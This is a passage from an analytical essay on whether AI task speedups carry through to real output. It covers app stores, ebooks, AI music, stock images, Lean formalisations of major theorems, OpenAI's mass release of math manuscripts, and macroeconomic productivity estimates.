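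The extra versions may improve a film's shots enough to justify the time, but more often each one probably adds less than the one before and takes just as long to review. AI could help by discarding obviously faulty versions before the director sees them. It would be less useful for choosing between two good versions, because that choice depends on what the director wants the film to be.

How much of the saving shortens the schedule therefore depends partly on when the filmmakers decide to stop revising. An independent team that runs out of money after a year has to stop then, but a large studio usually sets its release date far ahead and has good reason to keep improving the film until that date.

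## Apps, books and music: more products without matching use

Once an app, book or film is finished, people still have to find it and decide that it is worth their limited free time. So a gain that lasts through every stage of production can still be lost after the product is released.

### New apps in four stores

Demirer and colleagues found that individual developers published about 20% more releases after adopting agents. They also counted the new products in four software marketplaces and added up the total use of each month's new apps in the first three months after launch. They measured use by installs, except in Apple's store, where they could not see installs and counted user ratings instead.

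| Marketplace | New apps per month | Total use in first three months | Share of new apps with almost no users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 until early 2025, about 100,000 in April 2026 | flat | 79%, rising to 86% (under 10 ratings) |
| Google Play | 42,000 in January 2025, about 60,000 in 2026 | flat | small rise (up to 100 downloads) |
| Chrome Web Store | about 5,000 in 2023, about 13,000 in 2026 | falling, as it was before | 18%, rising to 31% (under 10 downloads) |
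| SourceForge | no acceleration | no data | no data |

The increase in new apps is broad but uneven. On Google Play, the increase followed a long decline from more than 120,000 new apps a month in 2020, and the counts are noisy because Google removes so many apps. The number of new Chrome extensions began to rise in 2024, before coding agents were common, perhaps because extensions are simple enough for autocomplete to make a difference.

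The number of new apps in Apple's store roughly doubled, while the share that reached ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%. So the number of new apps with at least a small audience grew by only about a third (from 21 out of 100 to 28 out of 200).

People could benefit even if total use stayed flat, by switching to new apps that suited them better. Demirer and colleagues reject this explanation because such apps would have attracted enough users to pass the threshold. Their conclusion is slightly too strong, because the number of apps that passed the threshold still rose by a third, according to the calculation above.

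### Low quality or slow discovery

Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations for the flat use. First, the extra apps may not be very good, because AI may have sped up coding much more than testing, polishing and adapting an app to what users want. Second, when apps are easier to make, developers also take on less promising projects.

The other explanation is that people don't find the apps. Search rankings, recommendations and word of mouth can only bring so many apps to anyone's attention, so each app gets less attention as the number of apps grows, even if quality stays the same.

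Both explanations predict more apps and less use per app, so the data can't separate them. A bad app that people ignored and a good app that nobody saw both get no ratings. A store could learn more by showing randomly chosen new apps to more people and checking how many kept using them. It may also be too early to tell, because the data cover barely a year of coding agents and an app may need several revisions before it becomes popular.

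Forecasts of app use depend on which explanation is right. If people ignore new apps because the quality is low, AI that can test and polish apps should increase their use. If people don't have enough attention for more apps, faster production will mostly divide the same audience among more apps until people get better ways to search.

### What readers gain from AI books

Books offer better evidence on quality, because Amazon shows what readers thought of a book as well as how many rated it. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* that new English-language ebooks rose from about 100,000 a month in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. The number of new travel books in the peak month was nine times as high in 2025 as in 2022, while the peak for education and teaching fell slightly.

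They drew a random sample of about 331,000 ebooks released from 2020 to 2025 and weighted it to represent all ten million. They measured use by the number of customer ratings, adjusted for the extra time older books had had to collect them. For about 48,000 of the books, they ran a 1,000-word preview through an AI detector. It found almost no AI text in books released before 2023, but by late 2025 it found some in over 60% of new titles.

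Average use fell as releases rose. Books with AI text received 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month, and their average score was 0.2 stars lower. Slow discovery can't easily explain the lower scores, because they come from people who found the book. Some readers may mark a book down because they suspect AI wrote it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines this suspicion in marketplace reviews. The accuracy of AI detectors varies sharply with how the text was produced, according to the same paper, so the AI shares are approximate.

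Much of the gap in use between books written with AI and those written without it comes from which authors use AI. New authors used it more, as did authors whose earlier books had sold poorly. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, only 35% to 40% of the gap remained. The gap also narrowed between 2023 and 2025, which they attribute mainly to better AI.

Readers can gain even while the average book gets worse, because with three times as many releases, there are more moderately popular books than before. The 200 most popular new titles in each category and month were no more popular than in the past, but titles ranked below them were more popular than before.

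Reimers and Waldfogel estimated how much books with AI text added to consumer surplus, the benefit readers get from books beyond what they pay. They compared each year's new books with the same list after removing those with AI text. The AI books raised the surplus by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025.

Because any one year's new books are a small part of what people could be reading or doing, the formula behind these figures is very close to:

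gain = 1/(1−a)^(1−r) − 1

Here a is the AI books' share of all use of that year's new books, and r, a number between 0 and 1, describes how readily readers swap one new book for another. Reimers and Waldfogel set r at 0.443, so a gain of 7.2% implies that a is about 12%. Although AI books were more than half of new titles by late 2025, they accounted for only about an eighth of the use. The gain is smaller than that share because many of their readers would otherwise have enjoyed a different new book. If readers swap more readily (r = 0.75), the gain falls to 3.2%, and if they swap less readily (r = 0.25), it rises to 9.8%.

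In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI could eventually raise readers' surplus by a quarter to a half. They had compared books from 2023–2025 with those from 2020–2022 and attributed every difference between the two periods to AI. The newest version, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), describes the gain only as modest. Even that may be too high, because the model doesn't subtract the time readers spend sorting through more titles. One author in the January data had 456 titles with a total of 37 ratings.

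### Established authors' output and income

Authors who were active before 2023 have published more books since then, so Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that AI has not displaced them. But their data don't include sales revenue. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, had daily sales records for 14,419 self-published works of genre fiction, such as romances and thrillers. They counted a book as substantially AI-written if a detector flagged more than a quarter of its full text. These books made up 20% of the titles and 12% of sales around launch.

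The most successful AI book sold about 80,000 copies, and AI books' share of sales rose from near zero in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026. So the low average doesn't mean that readers reject AI books as a class.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19-fold from early 2023 to early 2026, while revenue grew only ninefold. Their sample contains only books published since January 2023, so both figures start from a tiny base and exaggerate the growth. A book's earnings around its launch are a better comparison. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, these fell in seven of eight genres, even for books with no AI text. The exception was the fantasy, supernatural and horror group, where AI text appeared latest and was least common. This is only a correlation, but it is compatible with the finding about established authors, who may be publishing more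 books and earning less from each.

### How platforms direct attention

A platform can also decide how easily its customers find AI products. In the Deezer company announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, Wendel (2026) reports that the music streaming service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which is more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent, meaning someone had manipulated the play counts. If that rate still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks is below 0.5% of all streams.

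Deezer keeps the tracks it identifies as AI-generated out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. This reduces how often those tracks are played, so the figures don't show how much people would listen to them if Deezer treated all music alike. The comparison is also uneven because uploads are all new, while streams include decades of famous songs. New tracks by unknown human musicians probably get few plays too.

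The change over time is more informative, because Deezer already had this policy a year earlier. Deezer announced in *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025) that it was receiving 30,000 AI tracks a day in September 2025, 28% of all uploads. They made up about 0.5% of streams at the time, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer*. Since then, daily AI uploads have tripled and their share of streams has grown two- to sixfold, so use has roughly kept up with supply, though from a very low level and with an unknown amount of fraud.

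Poor sound is probably not the main obstacle to AI music finding listeners. In a survey commissioned by Deezer, 97% of 9,000 people failed to tell AI songs from a human one in a blind test. But a song that sounds human can still be dull, and 45% of streaming users said they would like to filter out AI music altogether.

Use grew much more at a large marketplace for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses, bloggers and journalists license. In December 2022 the site began to accept AI images if sellers labelled them, but it barred AI images from some markets, including those for images containing brand names. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) used the barred markets as a comparison group. The newest estimates, in *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026), are that image production rose by 136% and total sales by 82%.

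About 60% of the rise in production thus passed through to sales, although sales per new image fell by roughly a quarter. Buyers on this site search for something specific, such as a woman filling up a car, so a larger stock makes them more likely to find a suitable picture. In the 2025 version of the study, sales grew proportionally more in small, specialised markets, which fits this explanation. The sales figures may still overstate the benefit. Customers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, so they can license more without spending more, and some may have moved from rival sites.

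Sales of images made without AI fell by 28%, and the number of artists selling them fell by 29%. In *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, Waikar (2025) reports that Goldberg thinks the artists who left were probably the weaker ones. A forecaster who counted only the AI images sold would therefore overstate the market's growth.

Attention also seems to be scarce on Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) found in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* that after a well-known AI image generator launched, viewers paid less attention to illustrations by artists who had not adopted AI as their main tool, and those artists posted less. Comic artists were less affected because a comic needs a consistent style from one picture to the next, a requirement that also makes AI animation difficult.

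### Products that are valuable to a few people

Counting users can badly understate what a product is worth. Suppose a scheduling tool saves each of eight clinic staff an hour a week. At $40 an hour, that is worth about $16,000 a year. In Apple's store, the tool would count as an app with almost no users. Many apps with a few hundred users would too, because most people never leave a rating.

As with METR's Cadillac tasks, it is also a mistake to value such a tool at what it would have cost to make by hand. If the tool is worth $48,000 to the clinic, the clinic would have been right to refuse to commission it for $60,000 before AI. At $3,000, the tool brings a net benefit of $45,000. Counting users would miss nearly all of the tool's value, while using the old production cost would overstate it by $12,000.

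The objection is weaker for products aimed at the public. Someone who lists an app in a store usually hopes that strangers will use it, and an app that attracts none has mostly failed, whatever the reason. So the flat totals are reasonable evidence about new consumer apps. They don't cover improvements to older apps, or the software that companies build for their own use, which Demirer and colleagues acknowledge leaving out. Chen and Stratton's company data cover some of that internal software and show no clear rise in finished tasks. But records from engineering teams would also miss a tool that a nurse built with AI for a single ward.

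## Computer-checked mathematics: where most of the gain comes through

Mathematics has the strongest evidence against heavily discounting every AI speedup, even though many large speedups shrink on the way to the finished product. In 2026, AI agents completed two projects in under four weeks each. Mathematicians had expected one to take years, and the other had looked too long for people to attempt.

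Both projects formalised an existing proof, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check it. As Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, every step of a formal proof must be checked against the axioms of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are so many steps that people generally leave the checking to software.

### Two formalisations

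Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has £1 million over five years to formalise a modern version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. In August 2026, agents running Anthropic's Claude formalised an older version in 11 days.

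The other project concerned groups, which describe symmetry mathematically. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and about 100 mathematicians spent decades proving that their list of them was complete. This result is called the classification of finite simple groups. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) describes how the company Axiom Math formalised the proof.

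| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Classification of finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Anthropic | Axiom Math |
| Time taken | 11 days | 24 days |
| AI agents | dozens | dozens |
| Human direction | one researcher | 31 named contributors |
| Human proof | 129 pages, resting on many earlier papers | about 15,000 pages |
| Lines of Lean | 13.4 million | 43.1 million |

Five years is about 166 times as long as 11 days, but the two Fermat projects had different goals. Buzzard had promised only to reduce the theorem to mathematics known in the 1980s, whereas Claude proved all of it. But he had also promised to add modern number theory to Lean's shared library and to build a guide for exploring the proof. He writes on his blog, in Xena's *FLT* (2026), that this work is still to be done. He also wonders whether Anthropic spent more than his £1 million.

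The 11 days don't include the time between finishing the proof and publishing it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents began on 7 August, and Buzzard reported the announcement four weeks later, on 4 September. Anthropic had emailed him to ask him to examine the proof, but he took the sender for a crank and didn't read the email properly until a week later. Even so, four weeks is only about 1/65 of five years.

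There is no human formalisation of the classification to compare with. The work of the original authors is not comparable either, because they had to discover the proof that Axiom's agents translated and repaired. In a discussion among Lean users (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024), one person thought it "hopeless" to get people to formalise something so long and suggested it as a challenge for AI. Formalising it was therefore a new task in METR's sense, so the hours saved are a poor measure of its value.

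The project took little labour for its size. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors. If all of them had worked on all 24 days, the total would be 744 person-days, or about three working years, for 15,000 pages. This excludes any earlier work on the company's tools or on the plan it gave the agents.

### Why the gain survives

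Someone using Lean writes both a theorem's statement and its proof as code. Lean's kernel, the part of the program that checks proofs, then tests whether each step follows from the axioms, definitions and previously proved theorems. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof and the agent tries again.

Without Lean, people would have had to do this checking. Anthropic reports that the Fermat proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Even at ten minutes each, a person would need about 4,900 hours to check them, or nearly two and a half working years. By Amdahl's law, that step would have cancelled most of the gain. In the layered software model, Lean turns partial automation, in which a person reviews the AI's work, into full automation.

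Mathematicians have faced backlogs of unchecked proofs before. In 1908, a prize for proving Fermat's Last Theorem attracted 621 incorrect attempts in its first year. When Wiles announced a proof in 1993, reviewers needed two months to find a serious gap, and he spent about a year repairing it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the general problem a "trust bottleneck", because no researcher can personally verify every result.

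Automatic checking also stops errors from accumulating. If each of the 29,500 theorems had a 99.9% chance of being right and nobody checked them, about 30 would be wrong, and the chance of a flawless proof would be roughly one in seven trillion. Long chains are risky in the model by Demirer, Horton and colleagues for the same reason. Lean checks each step with almost no human time, so the agent has to redo only the step that failed.

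Failed attempts therefore take up little human time. The Fermat agents produced about six billion tokens (the word fragments in which language models write), or nearly 450 for each line of the finished proof. A line of code rarely needs more than 20 or 30, so most of the output must have been reasoning and discarded attempts. Nobody had to read the failed proofs, whereas the makers of an AI film have to watch the clips they discard.

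A proof that passes Lean's check is also more trustworthy than a security patch that passes its tests, because tests cover a limited number of cases and Lean checks the whole argument. The remaining risk is a bug in Lean itself, and its developers have fixed at least one that could have let a false proof through.

But a checker alone was not enough. In Anthropic's first attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that records which theorems depend on which, so that many agents can work at once and reuse each other's results.

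### What people still did

People chose both theorems. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, provided the mathematical guidance for Fermat, occasionally telling the agents what to do next, such as to "push" one major theorem "to be done soon". Axiom's engineers and mathematicians also directed their agents and consulted experts in group theory about the published proof. Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where its formal proof had to depart from the published one, including a faulty argument that had to be replaced.

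People also have to check that the formal statement is the theorem mathematicians had in mind, because Lean can confirm only that the proof establishes the statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it allows a, b and c to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

For the real Fermat proof this check was easy, because Lean's main library, Mathlib, already contained a statement that experts had approved, and a program confirmed that Claude had proved that statement. The statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them for groups that Mathlib doesn't yet include. By mid-November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

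He considers the proof itself by far the best evidence that the statement is right. If a faulty definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and Lean should have rejected every proof of it. But a list with an extra group might still pass if the theorem claims only that every finite simple group is on the list.

Still, the 5,600 lines of definitions are only about 1/7,700 of the whole proof. An expert reading 100 lines an hour could check them in 56 hours, while reading all 43.1 million lines would take more than 200 working years. The time people need depends on how hard the theorem is to state, not on how long the proof is. That time can still be long, since a recent attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, needed over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

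### Rebuilding the code of video games

Some software has an equally good automatic check. Hobbyists rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, which lets them repair or adapt old games. Volunteer teams used to spend years on this, but by October 2026 they were using AI, as 404 Media reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026). TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the work suits AI agents because a computer can compare the result with the original game.

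An agent can rewrite one part of the program, compile it, compare the result with the original machine code, and try again until the two match. The original game serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one. But in most software projects, people are still deciding what the program should do while others are writing it.

Rebuilt code can match the original and do exactly what it did, but still be hard to read because its names and structure don't help a programmer understand it. That is a problem for anyone who wants to change the game. The speedup also disrupted the hobby. On 15 October the site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work.

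### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Automatic checking covered only part of the work in OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026. The company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The average result used as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

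The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. Three withdrawals in one day are weak evidence of how many errors the other manuscripts contain, because experts had barely begun to read them. OpenAI warned that some results without a formal proof "could have issues", according to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release.

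About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but that figure overstates how much of the work a computer had checked. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code and notes that for about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. If that proportion holds for all the manuscripts with code, about 39% of the 722 manuscripts have code that states their main result. As of November, nobody had systematically tested whether the statements in the code matched those in the papers.

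For the rest, human review limits the pace, as it does for pull requests and security reports. Anthropic notes that understanding a new result well enough to trust it can take months or years. If a specialist spent one month on each of the 722 manuscripts, reviewing them all would take about 60 years of work. Specialists can work in parallel and will skip many of the papers, but the model needed only hours for each result.

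### Understanding and using the results

A fully checked proof still has to be useful to someone. The number theorists who read about Claude's Fermat proof already believed the theorem, and Buzzard had been 99.9% sure of the published proof. He writes that the formalisation "tells us essentially nothing" mathematically but a great deal about what AI can now formalise. The classification project added more because it exposed a real fault in the published argument and produced a new result in group theory.

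*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) argues that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise results on packing spheres as densely as possible, which a team of mathematicians was already working on. AI made writing the code far faster, but the team found that cleaning it up took more trouble than it was worth. They threw it away and wrote their own code for the library they wanted, still with AI's help.

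Avigad and colleagues also think Anthropic's Fermat code probably has little lasting value. Buzzard had told Anthropic that such code was now robust enough to build on. Both opinions can be right, because mathematicians may be able to build on 13 million lines of code and still prefer a shorter, better organised version.

Correctness is worth more when a result is new. Avigad and colleagues write that OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up" is mostly incomprehensible to human readers, but that its Lean version left little doubt that the result was right. They criticize the October release more harshly, calling most of its written explanations "impenetrable". But they praise two earlier AI results, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, that mathematicians later built on.

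The mathematicians advising OpenAI called the October release "the beginning, not the completion", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release*. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results. These events may help, but they add to the hours experts must spend on the results.

### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Most sciences have no equivalent of Lean, so scientists have to run experiments to test their ideas. In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages, such as testing and checking.

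Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week would mean doing the same work about 1.2 times as fast. The hours saved are people's own estimates, and METR's first trial found such estimates unreliable. Google also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI tools to scientists.

Research can speed up even as its backlog of untested hypotheses grows. Suppose a laboratory used to think of 10 hypotheses a year and test 8, and now thinks of 20 and tests 10. Its backlog grows five times as fast as before, but it tests 25% more hypotheses. If AI also helps it choose the best 10, the gain is larger. To measure the benefit with a survey, researchers would have to ask scientists how many hypotheses they tested and what they learned.

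### Verifiable and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, and expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI affects society. The contrast between Lean proofs and laboratory work fits this view. The formalisations and the rebuilt games are verifiable tasks, and most of their task-level speedup carried over to the whole project. Progress is slower where people must judge whether a proof is enlightening or an experiment is worth running.

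But a single piece of work can fall on both sides. A computer can settle whether the Fermat proof is correct, while mathematicians have to decide whether its code is worth keeping. Work can also move from one side to the other. Until recently, formalising a research paper took so long that authors rarely did it, and referees had to judge the proof themselves. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) now gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own papers. Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalise a well-known theorem about prime numbers in three days.

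It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing, because that would require measuring AI's performance on both kinds of work over time. Each of these projects gives a single result, on work chosen because AI might succeed at it. The closest thing to a repeated measure of open-ended work is Anthropic's test of research judgement, on which newer Claude models did better than older ones. So AI seems to be getting better at open-ended work too, even if it is improving faster at verifiable work.

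## National productivity: estimates built up from task savings

Economists cannot follow every product in a country from its first step to its last user, so they usually forecast AI's effect on national output by adding up the savings on single tasks. Their estimates of extra productivity growth range from under 0.1% to nearly 2% a year, even when they use the same theorem.

### Hulten's theorem

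According to Hulten's theorem, a small cost saving at one task raises an economy's total output by about the percentage saved times the task's share of all costs. If bookkeeping makes up 2% of a country's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the saving frees 0.2% of the country's resources, so the country can produce about 0.2% more. In an efficient economy, an extra hour of work is worth about the same in any industry, so it hardly matters which one takes up the freed hours.

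The theorem can be applied without knowing where the bottlenecks are. That is convenient for small changes, but it makes the theorem unreliable for large ones because it assumes the task's share of costs is fixed. When the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1, that share falls as the task gets cheaper.

The table shows how much output rises when a task with an 11% share gets faster and workers can move the saved hours to other tasks.

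| Task speedup | σ = 0 (Amdahl's law) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 5 times | 9.6% | 13.4% | 19.4% |
| 100 times | 12.2% | 23.2% | 66% |

For a fivefold speedup, the choice of σ doubles the answer.

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extend the theorem to large changes. Complements make losses bigger and gains smaller than the theorem predicts. Allowing for this nearly triples the estimated damage that the oil shocks of the 1970s did to world output. Over longer periods, spending drifts towards industries that improve slowly, which is known as Baumol's cost disease. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that this drift took 20 percentage points off the growth of American total factor productivity (TFP, or output relative to labour and capital combined) between 1948 and 2014.

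### From Claude conversations to 1.8% a year

Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory applied the theorem to AI in Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). Their calculation has four steps:

1. Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated how long a professional would have needed for each task without AI, and how long the user spent with it. On average AI cut the time by 80%, a task speedup of 5.
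2. Tamkin and McCrory matched the conversations to tasks in the O*NET database and had Claude estimate how much of each occupation's time goes to each task.
3. They weighted each occupation by its share of American wages and assumed no gain on tasks that didn't appear in the conversations. The tasks that did appear make up about 11% of paid work.
4. They assumed σ = 1, so the logarithm of the total gain is about 0.11 × ln 5, or 0.177. People usually quote this as roughly 17% more output, although as an ordinary percentage it is 19%.

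Spread over ten years, the gain adds 1.8% a year to labour productivity (output per hour), which would double its recent growth rate, and about 1.1% a year to total factor productivity (TFP). Tamkin and McCrory don't offer these figures as a prediction, because they assume that the whole economy adopts AI within ten years and that AI doesn't improve in the meantime.

The 80% saving is the weakest number in the calculation. The conversations don't record the time people spend checking or correcting Claude's work afterwards. Randomised trials have mostly found savings between 14% and 56%, and some found none. With a saving of 40%, the same formula gives about 0.6% a year.

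METR objects that people bring Claude the tasks it helps with most, so the conversations are not a fair sample even of the work AI can do. It also objects that each O*NET task is a group of tasks. One of them covers preparing invoices, reports, memos, letters and financial statements. Suppose this takes an office worker ten hours a week, and the worker uses Claude only for memos that used to take one hour. The memos now take 12 minutes, so the whole group takes 9.2 hours, which is 1.09 times as fast, rather than five times. If every group were like this one, the gain for the economy would be 0.9% over the whole decade.

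Anthropic's own follow-up shows how much the estimate depends on these groups. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, repeated the calculation with a million conversations. The first version had counted any task with at least 15 conversations. In the larger sample, many rarer tasks met that threshold, and counting them all would have raised the estimate to about 5 percentage points a year. The team instead required 200 conversations because that threshold reproduced the earlier result of 1.8%, so the second estimate does not independently confirm the first.

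### Anthropic's revision

Appel and colleagues then reduced each task's gain according to how often Claude succeeded at it, and tried other values of σ between the tasks within a job. They made both adjustments for conversations on Claude's website and for companies' use of Claude through its API.

| Assumptions | Website, percentage points a year | API, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
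| σ = 1, adjusted for success | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| σ = 0.5, adjusted for success | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| σ = 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The two corrections overlap. Allowing for failures lowers the website estimate by a third when σ is 1, but by only about a tenth when σ is 0.5. This is because if slow tasks already limit how quickly a job gets done, it matters less whether AI makes the fast ones five times faster or three times faster.

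The σ = 0.5 figures may be too low for people who can rearrange their day, because the formula keeps each worker's division of time fixed. With an 11% share and a fivefold speedup, it gives 0.9% a year. Letting workers move the saved hours to wherever they are most useful raises that to 1.3%.

The figures may also be too high, because the team allowed for bottlenecks only within an occupation. It added up the occupations with Hulten's theorem, so in the estimate, faster programmers raise national output in proportion to their wages even if the people who review or sell the software can't keep up. In the 2025 version, software developers contributed 19% of the total gain, more than any other occupation. The GitHub study found a large gap between code written and software released for this same group.

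### Acemoglu's lower estimate

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) also uses Hulten's theorem but estimates that AI will raise TFP by at most 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. That is about a sixteenth of Tamkin and McCrory's TFP figure.

Nearly all of the difference comes from two inputs: the share of work affected and the saving on each task. Acemoglu assumes that AI could help with a fifth of tasks and that using it would be profitable for about a quarter of those, so it affects about 4.6% of work within the decade. The Claude estimate uses 11%, which is 2.4 times as large. Acemoglu also assumes that AI cuts labour costs on the affected tasks by 27%, the average from early trials of chatbots. The Claude estimate uses an 80% saving, which is three times as large, and taking its logarithm, which assumes σ = 1, doubles it. Multiplying 2.4 by 6 gives a factor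 of about 14, and differences in how the two estimates treat capital account for most of the rest.

The dispute is therefore mainly about how much work AI speeds up and by how much, not about bottlenecks. Both of Acemoglu's inputs describe AI as it was in about 2023, before agents could carry out long tasks, so his figure is too low for current systems. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel replaced some of his inputs in 2024 and calculated an extra 0.7 percentage points of TFP growth a year.

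### Growth with weak links

Jones and Tonetti allow the set of automated tasks to change. In their model, a firm hands a task to a machine once the machine is as cheap as a person. The firm gains nothing at first because the two cost the same, but it gains later because machines improve faster than people, by at least 3 percentage points a year in the American data. After ten years at that rate, the machine does about a third more work than a person would for the same money.

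They then estimate that about 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did. When the list of automated tasks is fixed, the tasks that people still do soon limit the gains from better machines. An estimate based on a fixed 2025 list of AI tasks may therefore miss most of the long-run gain, even if it gets the savings on those tasks right.

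The same weak links slow future growth. Automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth keeps accelerating. But if automation continues at its historical pace, the growth rate reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes and incomes in the model become infinite, but only around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks that people do.

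The dates are speculative. Jones and Tonetti call the paper preliminary, and they asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each year, a method they describe as a "heroic measurement".

### Time saved in Denmark

The best evidence on how much time AI saves across ordinary jobs comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots can help with, including accounting, teaching and software development, and linked their answers to government records of pay and hours.

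In late 2024, chatbot users reported saving 2.8% of their working hours on average, whereas trials in some of the same occupations had often found productivity gains above 15%. Humlum and Vestergaard attribute the difference to the trials' concentration on jobs where chatbots help most and to many workers' lack of the employer support that the trials provided.

The 11 occupations account for about 20% of hours and earnings in Denmark. Even if everyone in them saved 2.8% of their time, Hulten's theorem would imply only about 0.6% more national output in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. That pace is well above Acemoglu's and well below Tamkin and McCrory's.

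The updated study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), follows earnings and hours to December 2024. Both changed no differently for chatbot users than for similar non-users, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%. The study found no effect even among people who used chatbots daily or reported saving more than an hour a day.

This doesn't show that output stayed the same. In the 2025 version, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3% to 7% of workers' productivity gains reached their pay. At that rate, a 2.8% gain would raise earnings by at most 0.2%, too little for the study to detect. The researchers had no company accounts after 2022, so they couldn't measure output directly. Their data also end before coding agents became common.

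The study found that about 85% of users moved at least some of the time they saved to other tasks. Chatbots had created new tasks for 8% of users, rising to about 17% where employers promoted the tools. Around 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI's output or enforcing rules on its use, and 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% had extra work because of AI, largely from monitoring and responding to their students' use of it.

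### Firms and national accounts

Firms report similar results. A 2026 study by Yotzov and colleagues, cited by Humlum and Vestergaard, found that firms widely used generative AI but saw little effect on employment or revenue per worker. Chen and Stratton's data on software companies are consistent with this finding.

Official US productivity figures look stronger. Labour productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Quarterly figures fluctuate, and this one was revised up from a first estimate of 3.6%. Over the full year, productivity rose 2.4%. It has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2% a year since 1947.

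If AI were already adding 1.8 percentage points to the previous business cycle's 1.5% productivity growth, growth would be 3.3%. In the latest year, it was only 0.9 points above the previous cycle's rate, and that increase includes the effects of everything else as well as any from AI. Some of the improvement since 2019 also came before ChatGPT existed.

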